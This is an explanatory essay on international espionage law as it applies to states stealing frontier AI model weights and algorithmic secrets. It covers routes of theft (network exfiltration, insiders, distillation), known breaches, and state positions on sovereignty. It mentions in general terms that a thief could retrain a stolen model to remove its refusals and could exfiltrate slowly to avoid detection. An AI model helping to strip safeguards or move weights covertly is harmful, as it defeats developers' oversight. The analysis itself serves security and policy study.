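# International Espionage Law and the Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights by States

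## What would a state steal from an AI company, and has it happened?

International espionage law is the body of rules on what one state may do to learn another's secrets. It is loose because no treaty bans peacetime spying in general, and because governments disagree about whether copying data from a foreign company's computers breaks some other rule. Frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level that exists at the time, are a fairly new kind of secret that falls under this law. A small number of companies build them, and most of these companies keep the models to themselves and sell access. A state that wants such a model and can't build one might steal it. Whether the uncertainty of the law makes that more likely is an open question.

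Where no treaty applies, states fall back on customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as law. Similarly, people queue at a bus stop without having signed an agreement, and they object when someone pushes to the front.

Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, a state's belief that law requires or permits what it does. This belief separates a rule from a habit. Nearly everyone puts up an umbrella when it rains, but nobody thinks they owe it to others to do so. A lawyer looking for a customary rule therefore has to study both what states do and why they think they may or must do it. This is difficult with spying because governments do a great deal of it and rarely explain themselves.

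### Model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model gets good at its task. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. RAND (2024), the American research organization whose study of weight security most later work builds on, put the size of frontier models at the time in the terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer portable drive.

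A stolen copy of the weights can do whatever the original can, and the original keeps working, so "theft" is a slightly misleading word. The owner loses exclusive possession and cannot regain it, because a state that holds the weights can store them offline, duplicate them and pass them to an ally, all beyond the owner's control. By contrast, a company can change a stolen password, and a court can order the return of a stolen machine.

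A state that steals a model's weights avoids the training bill and the years of data collection and failed experiments behind the model, and pays only to run it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. These figures are old, and the gap has presumably widened, since the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

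According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs chips to run the model on and the model's architecture, the plan that determines how the weights combine. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might work it out from the weights file itself. The thief also needs experienced engineers to spread the model over many chips and keep it running, along with a good deal of supporting software that the weights file does not include. A state would need data centers full of chips to offer the model to its whole population, but far fewer to serve a few hundred analysts or hackers.

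A thief can also get around the owner's safeguards. AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor how customers use them. They can't monitor a copy on someone else's servers, and further training can remove the refusals. The main reasons to guard weights listed in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, include the risk that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the modified model.

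Stolen weights have limited value, however. The thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, while the owner goes on to develop the next one. The thief can't learn how to do the same from the weights alone.

### Algorithmic secrets

A thief trying to build better models of its own would want the company's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These include model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and methods for running it on fewer chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls them algorithmic insights and distinguishes them from weights by how they can be used. Weights let the holder use one particular model immediately, while a good method lets the holder build better models now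 and in later years.

Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. A spy who obtained the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but his government could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable.

Such methods are valuable because they save computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues summarize evidence that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They report this as a "roughly threefold" annual gain (2^(12/8), or about 2.8). Two years at that rate is three halvings, so a laboratory with methods two years ahead of a rival's could match the rival's model with about an eighth of the computing power.

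The figure covers all progress in methods, much of which researchers published openly, including the transformer, the design on which nearly all current language models rest. So it shows that methods are valuable, but not how much of that value any one company holds in secret. Secrets also lose value when another laboratory finds the same method on its own. That may take weeks or years, and a spy can't know beforehand how long it will take.

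Weights sit in one big file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but secrets are scattered. The same training method may exist in code on several laptops, a page of internal documentation, a chat thread and the memories of forty people. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short. Participants in a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an idea on the order of the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

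A state can use a stolen method, on the other hand, only if it has the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though a state without them could sell the method to one that has them. A country with a strong AI industry and good engineers but too few chips may therefore gain more from methods than from weights, because the methods let it do more with each chip. A country with little AI industry would probably prefer the weights.

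### Three routes

The most familiar route is exfiltration over a network, which means copying data out of a system without permission, usually leaving the original in place. The intruder gets into the company's systems from outside, finds the weights and sends a copy home. The size of the file makes this harder. Two terabytes take about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, and more than eighteen days if the intruder sends at a tenth of that rate to avoid notice. RAND considers the size an advantage for the defender because large transfers are easier to monitor and block. But the company sells access to its model around the clock, so it can't keep the weights in a room with no network connections.

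A state can also use an insider with authorized access, either an employee its intelligence service recruits or an agent it gets hired. This may well be the easier way to steal algorithmic secrets, since an engineer can leave with a training method in her head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty experts which attacks were feasible, and the experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. These were yes-or-no opinions from a small group, not a count of actual cases, but the result is unsurprising because people have to discuss these secrets to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also worry about leaks that involve no disloyalty, such as a researcher saying too much at a conference.

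Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without a break-in. The copier signs up for the ordinary service, asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The weights never leave the owner's servers. Distillation is a standard and legitimate technique, and the dispute is over using it on a competitor's model in breach of the terms of service. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this.

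### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. More than a hundred experts, including nominees of over thirty governments and international organizations, helped prepare this survey of the research.

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had "irreversibly leaked." It was referring to a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model that followed in January 2024. In both cases, the source seems to have been someone outside the company to whom it had given access. These leaks were breaches of trust and show that a leak cannot be undone, but they were not thefts by an intruder, and no state appears to have been involved.

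In the year since, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a state's theft of a frontier model. The closest case is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. Claims Journal reports in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) that the company admitted the first break-in affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks did not say whose models these were, and there is no sign that any of them was a frontier model. The break-ins also do not look like espionage. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators traced the first to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Fireworks has not named the culprit in the second, but it connects both to a wave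 of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it.

According to a Chinese-language account by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the intruders got in on October 6, and the company's first public notice, on October 9, reported no sign that they had reached any model data. The company corrected this on November 9, disclosing that unfinished weights were among the things exposed. The correction took a month even though a professional forensics firm was investigating and this type of attack is easy to notice. Such attacks can run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, which someone will eventually see on a bill.

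For a theft of weights to become public, the company has to notice the break-in and work out what was taken, and then it or its government has to disclose it. If any of these steps fails, outsiders can't tell that anything happened. The company still has its copy of the weights, and its service keeps running. A state that runs the stolen model on its own servers, for its own analysts, has no need to sell it or show it to anyone. Even when the theft is discovered, the company may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and the government may do so to avoid revealing how it found out. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) recounts how researchers from a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI in 2026. That break-in is known because the researchers reported it, which an intelligence service would not have done.

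The lack of any publicly known theft is evidence that none has happened, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who starts out thinking there is a one-in-five chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights should lower that to one in nine if she believes half of all such thefts would have become public by now, but only to one in six if she believes one in five would have. These numbers are invented, but the fewer thefts would become public, the weaker the evidence is. That depends mostly on how good the companies are at catching a state in the act, and the signs are not encouraging. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews put both companies at or below the third of five levels on RAND's scale, short of what would reliably stop a government's hackers, though Anthropic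 disputes the assessments.

All of this concerns weights, which a thief can steal over a network only by moving terabytes of data that the company might notice. Algorithmic secrets may leak without any such signal, since an engineer can explain a training method to a friend over dinner without creating any log entry.

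## Does international law forbid spying in peacetime?

People who steal a model's weights for a foreign state almost certainly commit a crime under the victim country's law, since nearly every country punishes espionage. Whether the state that sent them has broken international law is a separate question. The treaties that deal specifically with spies apply only in wartime. Lawyers have taken four positions on spying in peacetime: that states may spy because no rule forbids it, that spying within another state's territory breaches that state's sovereignty, that the law neither forbids nor authorizes spying, and that states have a limited right to spy.

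### The argument from silence

The argument that international law permits peacetime spying goes back to the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ). In 1926 the *Lotus*, a French steamer, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France objected that no rule allowed Turkey to try a foreigner for something that happened outside its territory. The court sided with Turkey, holding that it could prosecute unless France identified a rule prohibiting it, because "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

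One argument holds that states may spy in peacetime because they may do whatever international law does not forbid, and no treaty or customary rule forbids peacetime espionage. *The Riddle of the Sands* (2020), Terry's survey of the debate, reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned along these lines in 1991, but concludes that most peacetime spying is unlawful.

Lawyers dispute the first premise. The ICJ still seemed to rely on it in 2010, when it found that Kosovo's declaration of independence broke no rule and was therefore in accordance with international law. Judge Bruno Simma called this reasoning anachronistic. He argued that international law can be deliberately silent about an act, or tolerate it, without making it lawful.

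A bigger problem is the sentence that follows the famous one in the *Lotus* judgment. There the court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The presumption that a state may act unless a rule prohibits it therefore applies only on the state's own territory, and Turkey held its trial in Turkey. A spy who breaks into an office in a foreign capital is acting on another state's territory, so the judgment counts against him.

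The second premise is true, since no rule names espionage, but a rule about something else may still forbid the way a particular spy goes about it. Similarly, a driver in a hurry can break the speed limit even though no law forbids being in a hurry.

Some scholars add that spying promotes peace, since governments that can see each other's preparations are less likely to panic. Terry answers that many wars have broken out despite centuries of spying, and that faulty intelligence helped bring about the invasion of Iraq in 2003. This reply is weak, because nobody knows how many wars there would have been without spies. But the stability argument only gives states a reason to adopt a rule permitting espionage, and does not show that they have adopted one.

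### The argument from sovereignty

Terry's own case starts from territorial sovereignty, a state's right to govern its territory to the exclusion of other states. An agent who steals documents abroad, or bribes an official to hand them over, acts for one government on another's territory without permission, which breaches that right unless an exception applies. The ICJ took this approach in 1986, when it held, without needing a rule about spying, that unauthorized American reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua infringed Nicaragua's sovereignty. In 2008 Canada's Federal Court refused to give the country's intelligence service a warrant for intrusive operations abroad, reasoning that they would probably breach the same principle.

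One objection, made by the German lawyer Christoph Gusy, is that spying leaves territorial sovereignty intact because a spy does not stop anyone from governing. Terry replies that the rule covers the exercise of power "in any form," whether or not it interferes with the host state's government. This seems right for agents working inside the host state. If a foreign police officer quietly questioned a witness in Paris, it would not stop the French government from governing, but France would still have grounds for complaint.

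A more serious objection is that states have spied on each other's territory for centuries, so custom must by now have made an exception. Navarrete and Buchan (2019), in *Out of the Legal Wilderness*, accept that the practice is widespread. Nicaragua complained of 996 American overflights in ten months of 1984, and foreign submarines reportedly entered Swedish waters at least 93 times between 1962 and 1980. But a customary exception also requires *opinio juris*, which under the ICJ's test means that a state must claim the new right openly and other states must accept the claim. Navarrete and Buchan find practically no state that has claimed a right to spy on foreign soil.

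Most governments caught spying deny it, or refuse to confirm or deny it. Others claim it was a mistake. When a Soviet submarine ran aground in a restricted Swedish military area in 1981, the Soviet government blamed poor visibility during a training cruise.

The closest a state has come to openly claiming a right to spy in peacetime was in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, admitted the flights and defended them as a guard against surprise attack, but he did not claim a legal right to conduct them. Poland protested in the UN Security Council that the United States was turning a violation of law into official policy. The United States then gave up the flights, and Herter told a Senate committee that all espionage violates sovereignty.

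Navarrete and Buchan argue persuasively that governments' silence about some kinds of spying counts against the exception, because they defend other kinds in public. Britain told the Security Council in 1960 that reconnaissance from international airspace and waters was permissible, and the United States and Australia said the same about observation from space. A government that will publicly defend a satellite but not an agent probably sees a legal difference between them. This inference is not conclusive. A defender of the exception can say that governments keep quiet out of embarrassment or to protect their sources, and admitting to an agent may be more damaging than admitting to a satellite that everyone knows is there.

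### Why secret practice proves so little

Customary international law develops when one state acts and claims the right to do so, and other states object or accept the claim. Other states can't respond to an act that is secret, so Navarrete and Buchan don't count secret acts as state practice. A government also can't claim the right to do something while insisting that it didn't do it.

The same secrecy would also prevent anyone from proving that customary law bans espionage as such. A ban would exist only if states refrained from spying because they thought the law required it, and they plainly don't refrain. Their protests are also weak evidence of a ban, because victims usually call the spying "unacceptable" and perhaps expel some diplomats, without mentioning the law. An exception came in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked details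 of its worldwide surveillance. Brazil's president called the surveillance a breach of international law, and Venezuela and Indonesia made similar statements. These were legal claims, but only a minority of states made them.

A victim's silence is equally hard to interpret. The victim may not know about the operation, or it may be running a similar one and prefer not to start an argument about principle. In a 1999 memorandum, the US Defense Department suggested that spying may lack strong legal sanctions because a nation has no standing to complain about what it does itself. Terry doubts that international law contains any such doctrine. Even if it does, he argues, it would at most block the complaint and would not make the spying lawful.

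When neither side can prove the rule it relies on, the side with the burden of proof loses. The burden falls on the spying state if it needs an exception, and on the victim if it needs a prohibition. The general rule of sovereignty puts the burden on a state that sends an agent onto foreign soil. Governments disagree about whether that rule applies to a hacker who copies files from a foreign server without leaving home, so they also disagree about who bears the burden in that case. Terry thinks breaking into a server on the victim's soil is as much a breach as a burglary there, while Navarrete and Buchan regard the matter as unsettled.

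### A gap in the law

Many lawyers have concluded that international law neither permits nor prohibits spying. Every state may jail the foreign spies it catches, and the states that sent them never argue that the spying was lawful. Germany's Constitutional Court described espionage as "legally ambivalent." In 2007, John Radsan, a former CIA lawyer, advised scholars to accept that espionage is beyond the law and find other projects.

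Terry points out that this view is hard to reconcile with the *Lotus* principle. If everything not forbidden is allowed, spying cannot fall into a middle category. Anyone who believes in a gap has to agree with Judge Simma that international law can leave an act unaddressed without permitting it.

A country's right to jail spies doesn't show whether international law forbids spying. A country may fine a visitor for smoking in a restaurant even though international law has no rule about smoking. It may likewise punish a spy whether or not the state that sent him broke international law.

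The gap theory is right that "espionage" has no agreed legal definition and no body of rules attached to it, but international law still covers much of what spies do. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential expert guide to the law on cyber operations, states that customary law does not prohibit espionage as such, but that the methods used can make a particular operation unlawful. Terry takes the same approach, as do Navarrete and Buchan. It is the most convincing one, and it means assessing each operation by what the spy did, where, and to whom.

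### A limited right to spy

Lubin (2020), in *The Liberty to Spy*, thinks that looking only at methods and territory ignores the purpose of intelligence work. A state can't defend itself against an attack it doesn't know is coming. The UN Security Council depends on information from its members' intelligence services, and nuclear inspectors rely on similar help. He argues that if states have a right to defend themselves and a duty to keep the peace, they must also have a right to gather the information these tasks require.

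The right to spy that Lubin describes is what the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld called a liberty, which, unlike a claim, puts no one else under a duty. A passenger with a reserved seat has a claim to it, so others must leave it free. A passenger without a reservation is at liberty to take any empty seat, but nobody has to keep one for her. In Lubin's view, a state does no wrong by spying, and its target does no wrong by hiding its secrets and jailing the spies. This explains how spying could be lawful even though every state punishes it, which Terry had treated as a contradiction.

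Lubin limits this liberty by borrowing the doctrine of abuse of rights, under which a state may not use a right for a purpose other than the one it exists to serve. In his view, only two purposes justify spying in peacetime: national security, and international stability and cooperation. He lists four abuses: spying for personal interests, for corporate interests, to commit an internationally wrongful act, and to exploit post-colonial relations. His article covers the reasons for spying and leaves the choice of means to a separate set of rules that would govern operations under way.

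Lubin defines intelligence operations to include those aimed at foreign corporations, so his rules would cover copying a company's model weights. Whether the copying was lawful would depend heavily on its purpose. Lubin treats spying on an adversary's military capabilities as clearly legitimate and spying to help the national tourism industry as clearly illegitimate. He calls economic espionage a close call when it is necessary to protect a state's economic well-being.

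By these standards, a government that stole weights and passed them to a domestic AI company would be abusing its right. A government that stole them to learn what a rival's armed forces could do with the model would have a good defense. It is harder to classify a government that wants the model for its own analysts, or fears falling behind in a technology on which its security will depend. The stolen weights are the same whatever the motive, and a state can take them for one purpose and later use them for another. International courts do not presume an abuse of rights, so the victim would have to prove the motive of a state that probably denies the theft.

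Lubin's main difficulty is showing that the right he defends exists. He criticizes Navarrete and Buchan for treating secrecy as all or nothing. Much espionage is what he calls a shallow secret, meaning that everyone knows it happens but not the details, and he thinks such practice can shape custom. That is a fair point about practice, but it does less to establish *opinio juris*. Everyone knows that some people cheat on their taxes, but nobody concludes that they are entitled to. His account is better read as a sensible proposal for what the law should be than as a description of what states have accepted.

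### The treaties that do restrict spying

A few treaties restrict spying in particular places, whichever of these positions is correct:

- **Embassies and consulates.** Under the Vienna Conventions of 1961 and 1963, outsiders may not enter a mission's protected premises without consent or interfere with its archives and official correspondence. The archives keep this protection wherever they are. Diplomats and consular officers, for their part, must respect local law and may gather information only by lawful means.
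- **The territorial sea.** Foreign ships may pass through the waters up to 12 nautical miles from a coast if their passage is "innocent." Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), it is not innocent if they collect information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defense or security.
- **Airspace.** The Chicago Convention of 1944 confirms each state's sovereignty over the air above its land and territorial sea, and foreign government aircraft may not enter without permission.

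These treaties do little to protect an AI company. Its offices are not an embassy, its files are not diplomatic archives, and an intruder working over the internet uses no ship or plane. The treaties would matter mainly if a state used its diplomats. For example, a consular officer in San Francisco who paid an engineer for training code would breach the consular convention, because such bribery is against local law.

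When a diplomat is caught spying, the usual remedy is to send them home. In 1980 the International Court of Justice considered Iran's claim that it was justified in holding American diplomats hostage because they had been spying from the embassy in Tehran. The court found the spying allegation unsubstantiated and added that spying would not have excused the hostage-taking anyway, since diplomatic law has its own remedies for such abuses. It therefore did not have to decide whether espionage is unlawful in general.

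### Timor-Leste v. Australia

The ICJ came closer to addressing peacetime spying in 2014. Timor-Leste had gone to arbitration to escape a treaty with Australia about oil and gas in the Timor Sea, alleging that Australia had bugged its government's offices during the 2004 negotiations. In December 2013, while the arbitration was pending, Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer acting for Timor-Leste and took documents and data. Timor-Leste asked the ICJ to intervene.

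On March 3, 2014, the court ordered three provisional measures, which are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until a case is decided. Two, adopted by twelve votes to four, required Australia to ensure that nobody used the material to Timor-Leste's disadvantage and to keep it under seal. The third, adopted by fifteen votes to one, barred Australia from interfering in communications between Timor-Leste and its legal advisers about the arbitration, future negotiations over the maritime boundary, or related proceedings.

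At that stage the court had to decide only whether the right Timor-Leste claimed was plausible. It thought a state might well have a right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers during a dispute, and that this right might follow from the sovereign equality of states. It never decided whether the right exists or whether Australia had violated it. The 2004 bugging was not before the court, and Australia would neither confirm nor deny it. Australia returned the documents in 2015, and Timor-Leste dropped the case. The arbitration later ended without a ruling on the bugging either.

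Terry reads the order broadly, arguing that if taking a state's legal papers offends sovereign equality, so does using its other secrets to undermine its policies. This goes well beyond what the court wrote, which was about two parties to a dispute being on an equal footing. The search took place in Australia's own capital, so territorial sovereignty could not have helped Timor-Leste, but the court still found a plausible limit on what Australia could take. That limit protects a government's dealings with its lawyers and would not cover a company's training code.

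### Lawful, unregulated or tolerated

People who say that international law "allows" spying may mean that the law permits it, that no rule covers it, or that it breaks a rule that states don't enforce. In the last case, states could start enforcing the rule at any time.

Whether spying is lawful or merely tolerated affects how the victim state may respond. If the spying was lawful or unregulated, the victim has no legal complaint and may respond only in ways that are lawful in themselves, such as expelling diplomats. If it was unlawful but tolerated, the victim has a legal complaint that it chose not to press but may press next time. Outsiders often can't tell which view a government holds. A 2009 Swiss government legal opinion, which Navarrete and Buchan cite, observed that states generally treat espionage as an unfriendly act rather than a violation of international law.

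In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles records on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect, and China denied responsibility. Clapper also said that one had to salute the Chinese, and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, called the records a legitimate target and said his own government should be ashamed of failing to protect them.

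Neither man said that the theft was lawful. Their remarks are compatible with all three meanings, which is one reason a victim's mild reaction is poor evidence of a customary rule. The remarks do show that senior intelligence officials regarded the theft of government files as a normal part of spying. American officials responded differently when the victims were companies. In 2014 the Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American firms for commercial advantage. Model weights could be treated either way. They are a company's trade secret, but if a government uses the model for intelligence or defense, its rivals have the usual reasons to spy on it.

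## When does breaking into an AI company's network violate international law?

Suppose an intelligence service, working from its own country, breaks into the computers of a private AI company abroad. It copies the weights of the company's best model over a few weeks and then leaves. The company's systems keep working, and it goes on selling access to the model.

The company's government could accuse the other state of violating its sovereignty or of breaking the rule of non-intervention, which prohibits coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Governments broadly agree that non-intervention applies to hacking, but the rule seldom fits theft, which is rarely coercive. Sovereignty fits better, but governments disagree about whether remote hacking can violate it and how much harm the hacking must cause.

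Most governments have not published their own position on how international law applies to cyberspace. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states that have. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, puts the number at over 100 because it includes states that have spoken only through a joint African or European text. The list is still growing. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released positions in 2025, according to *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (Digital Watch, 2025), and Latvia's cabinet approved one on December 1, 2026, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The governments discussed below did not have model weights in mind, so applying their positions to weight theft takes some guesswork.

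### Any unauthorized access

The African Union takes the strictest view. In January 2024 it issued a Common Position on behalf of its 55 member states, available as *Common position of the African Union (2024)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center. The African Union considers it unlawful for a state to gain "any unauthorized access" to computer systems on another state's territory. It also rejects a *de minimis* threshold, a minimum amount of harm below which an intrusion would not count as a violation. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), an international law blog post, calls this "pure sovereignty," as opposed to the "relative sovereignty" of states that require some harm.

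On this view, the spies in the example break the law as soon as they get into the company's network, even if the company removes them before they copy anything. Similarly, someone who climbs through a stranger's window has trespassed even if he takes nothing.

The African Union opposes any threshold of harm because states' cyber capabilities differ enormously. It argues that a rule tolerating harmless intrusions would in practice "be reserved for the most powerful States," quoting the ICJ's *Corfu Channel* judgment. This is a fair point, and it also serves the interests of the Union's members, since a government that does little hacking abroad doesn't give up much by calling all of it illegal.

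France had taken a similar position in a 2019 defense ministry paper, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, which said that "any cyberattack against French digital systems" by another state breaches French sovereignty. France considers the gravity of the breach separately, when it decides how to respond. Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) interprets the paper to mean that penetrating a system is enough for a breach, regardless of what happens next. Most computer emergency teams and criminal laws treat break-ins the same way. But the paper uses the word "cyberattack" rather than "access," and elsewhere it says only that cyberattacks "may" violate sovereignty. Secretly copying a company's model weights probably counts as a cyberattack, though the wording leaves room to argue otherwise.

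Austria's 2024 paper comes closest to addressing the theft of weights because it mentions companies. According to the text in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, cyber espionage within a state's territory, "including industrial cyber espionage against corporations," may violate that state's sovereignty. Austria makes a sensible exception for data that merely passes through a country's networks without disturbing them, as ordinary email often does.

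Austria said only that such theft "may" be a breach, so it did not commit itself to calling every case one. Its conclusion is also hard to derive from its own general test of harm to territorial integrity or interference with the work of government. As the legal commentary site Just Security pointed out, a private company is not the government, and copying its files damages nothing physical. Austria can therefore treat corporate spying as a breach only by moving toward the African Union's view. Just Security asked why, if breaking into a chip maker's network is a breach, any other unauthorized access should be treated differently, and found no answer in Austria's paper.

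### Only certain effects

Many Western governments accept that sovereignty is a rule of international law but apply an effects threshold, under which a remote operation breaches it only if it causes certain harms. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives the fullest account of this view. Lawyers wrote it in their personal capacity at the invitation of a NATO-accredited center in Tallinn, so it is neither law nor NATO policy, but governments often borrow from it. The lawyers had to agree unanimously on each rule, and the commentary records their disagreements.

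Under the manual, as Just Security sets it out, the lawfulness of an operation carried out from abroad depends on two things:

- **Territorial integrity.** The question is how far the operation infringed it. Physical damage is enough, and so is loss of functionality, meaning that equipment stops doing its job. The experts could not agree about operations that only affect data, or about planting malware that has not yet done anything.
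- **Inherently governmental functions.** These are tasks that belong to the state alone, such as holding elections or collecting taxes. An operation that interferes with them, or takes them over, breaches sovereignty even if it breaks nothing.

The manual does not treat spying as unlawful in itself, but the same tests apply to it. If the intruders crashed the company's servers while installing their tools, the crash could breach sovereignty even though copying the weights did not.

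If the intruders copy the weights without crashing any computers, the theft does not breach sovereignty under either test, however valuable the weights are. The company's computers work as well as they did before, and training a commercial model is not a governmental function. An intruder who breaks a few machines may well breach sovereignty, even without stealing anything.

The legal answer may change once the company discovers the intrusion. Austria, for example, considers it a violation when spies get into a foreign ministry's network and the ministry has to shut down the whole system to clean it. An AI company might also take its cluster offline for several days, and its government could argue that the spies had caused a loss of functionality. But careful victims often shut down compromised systems, so accepting this argument would indirectly introduce something close to the African Union's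 rule. It would also make the lawfulness of a theft depend on whether anybody noticed it.

Japan is usually placed in this camp. Its contribution to the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) says that causing physical damage or loss of functionality to critical infrastructure may violate sovereignty, but not that anything less is lawful. Japan also cited the American flights over Nicaragua, which the ICJ treated as a breach of sovereignty separate from intervention. That precedent is hard to reconcile with the effects threshold, because the reconnaissance planes damaged nothing. A defender of the threshold would answer that a plane, unlike a hacker, enters the country, and much of the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

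### No separate rule, or no clear answer

The United Kingdom rejects the premise, shared by both of these camps, that international law has a rule against violating sovereignty by hacking. Speaking as attorney general, Wright (2018) said in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* that "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law." He accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to the international system, but did not think a prohibition on hacking beyond non-intervention could be derived from it.

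Braverman (2022), a later attorney general, kept to this position in *International Law in Future Frontiers*. She argued that any prohibition must be clearly established, and that the general concept of sovereignty is too vague to supply one. She preferred to ask whether an operation is coercive, and she distinguished coercion from "routine and legitimate information-gathering." On the British view, the theft of weights in the example is hostile but breaks no rule of international law.

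The United States has left the question more open. In the United Nations compendium, it stated that remote operations against computers in another country "do not constitute a per se violation of international law," and that this is perhaps clearest when they have no effects or *de minimis* effects. But it also wrote that an operation without consent could violate international law "in certain circumstances," even if it falls short of force or intervention. It did not explain which ones.

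Copying a file has almost no effect on the computer that holds it, so the theft is probably lawful under the American statement. According to Just Security, the United States, Canada and New Zealand have also argued that international law does not regulate pure espionage. But a government could still argue that the theft is unlawful because losing a frontier model is more than a *de minimis* effect. The law doesn't settle whether "effects" means effects on the computer or on the country.

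### Why copying a file seldom coerces anyone

If the sovereignty argument fails, the obvious fallback is the rule of non-intervention, because all of these governments accept it. Under the ICJ's *Nicaragua* judgment, a state breaks this rule by coercing another state on a matter that state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political or economic system or its foreign policy.

Austria defines coercion as forcing a state to act, or to refrain from acting, against its will. The African Union defines it as a policy designed to restrain another state's will, whether or not it succeeds. Braverman went further than many lawyers, arguing that coercion can include depriving a state of control over matters it is entitled to decide, even when no one can identify anything specific it was forced to do. Her examples were attacks on hospitals, energy supplies, the financial system and elections.

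None of these definitions fits the theft very well. Afterward, the government can still regulate, fund, tax or ban AI. The theft may weaken its position, but it does not force the government to choose any particular policy.

Defeating an export ban does not seem enough to make the theft coercive, although it is the best argument for that view. If the government had forbidden the company to send its weights to the country that stole them, the theft deprives the government of control over who gets the model, which is coercion on a broad reading of Braverman's definition. But all successful spying defeats somebody's decision to keep a secret, and counting that as coercion would leave no room for the legitimate information-gathering that Braverman wanted to protect.

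France has written that interference that causes or may cause harm to its economic system may breach the rule of non-intervention, and that passage does not mention coercion. A French lawyer could argue that this covers the theft of a leading AI company's main asset, but few other governments have described the rule so broadly.

It also matters that the victim is a company. Chatham House, the London research institute, argues in a legal analysis that hacking one private firm seldom touches a state's sovereign functions. In its example, a state agent who hacks into a company's computer to extort a ransom is coercing the company, not its state, so the hack isn't intervention. When hackers suspected of working for Iran wiped the drives of the Sands Casino in 2014, the United States treated the attack as a crime and not as a breach of international law.

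The attack on Sony Pictures later that year is harder to classify. The hackers stole confidential data and disabled more than 70 percent of the company's computers, apparently to stop the release of a comedy about North Korea. The United States blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions. But Secretary of State John Kerry said the attack "violated international norms" without naming a rule.

A state that stole model weights could violate the rule against intervention if it used them as leverage, for example by threatening to publish them unless the victim's government lifted its restrictions on chip exports. The threat would be the violation, because it would coerce that government over its foreign policy, but it would not change whether copying the weights was lawful.

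### Changing the facts

Small changes to the example can change the result, so the table applies each position to five versions of it. Most entries are inferences, since none of these bodies has addressed the exact case.

| What the foreign service does | African Union | *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a company's weights from abroad | Breach | No breach | No breach | Probably no breach |
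| Sends an officer to plug in a device | Breach | Probably a breach | Unclear | Probably a breach |
| Disables the company's servers | Breach | Breach | Breach only if coercive | Possibly a breach |
| Alters the training data | Breach | Experts divided | Breach only if coercive | Possibly a breach |
| Copies weights from a defense ministry | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach | Probably no breach |

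The effects threshold applies only to remote operations. An intelligence officer who enters the data center and plugs a device into a server acts on another state's territory without its consent, so the older arguments about human spies apply. The American statement that there is no *per se* violation also covers only remote operations. The United Kingdom's position is less clear, because Wright denied a rule specific to computers, while Braverman's demand for a clearly established prohibition extended to "other matters" too. The odd result is that international law may treat two thefts of the same file differently because one thief worked remotely and the other entered the country.

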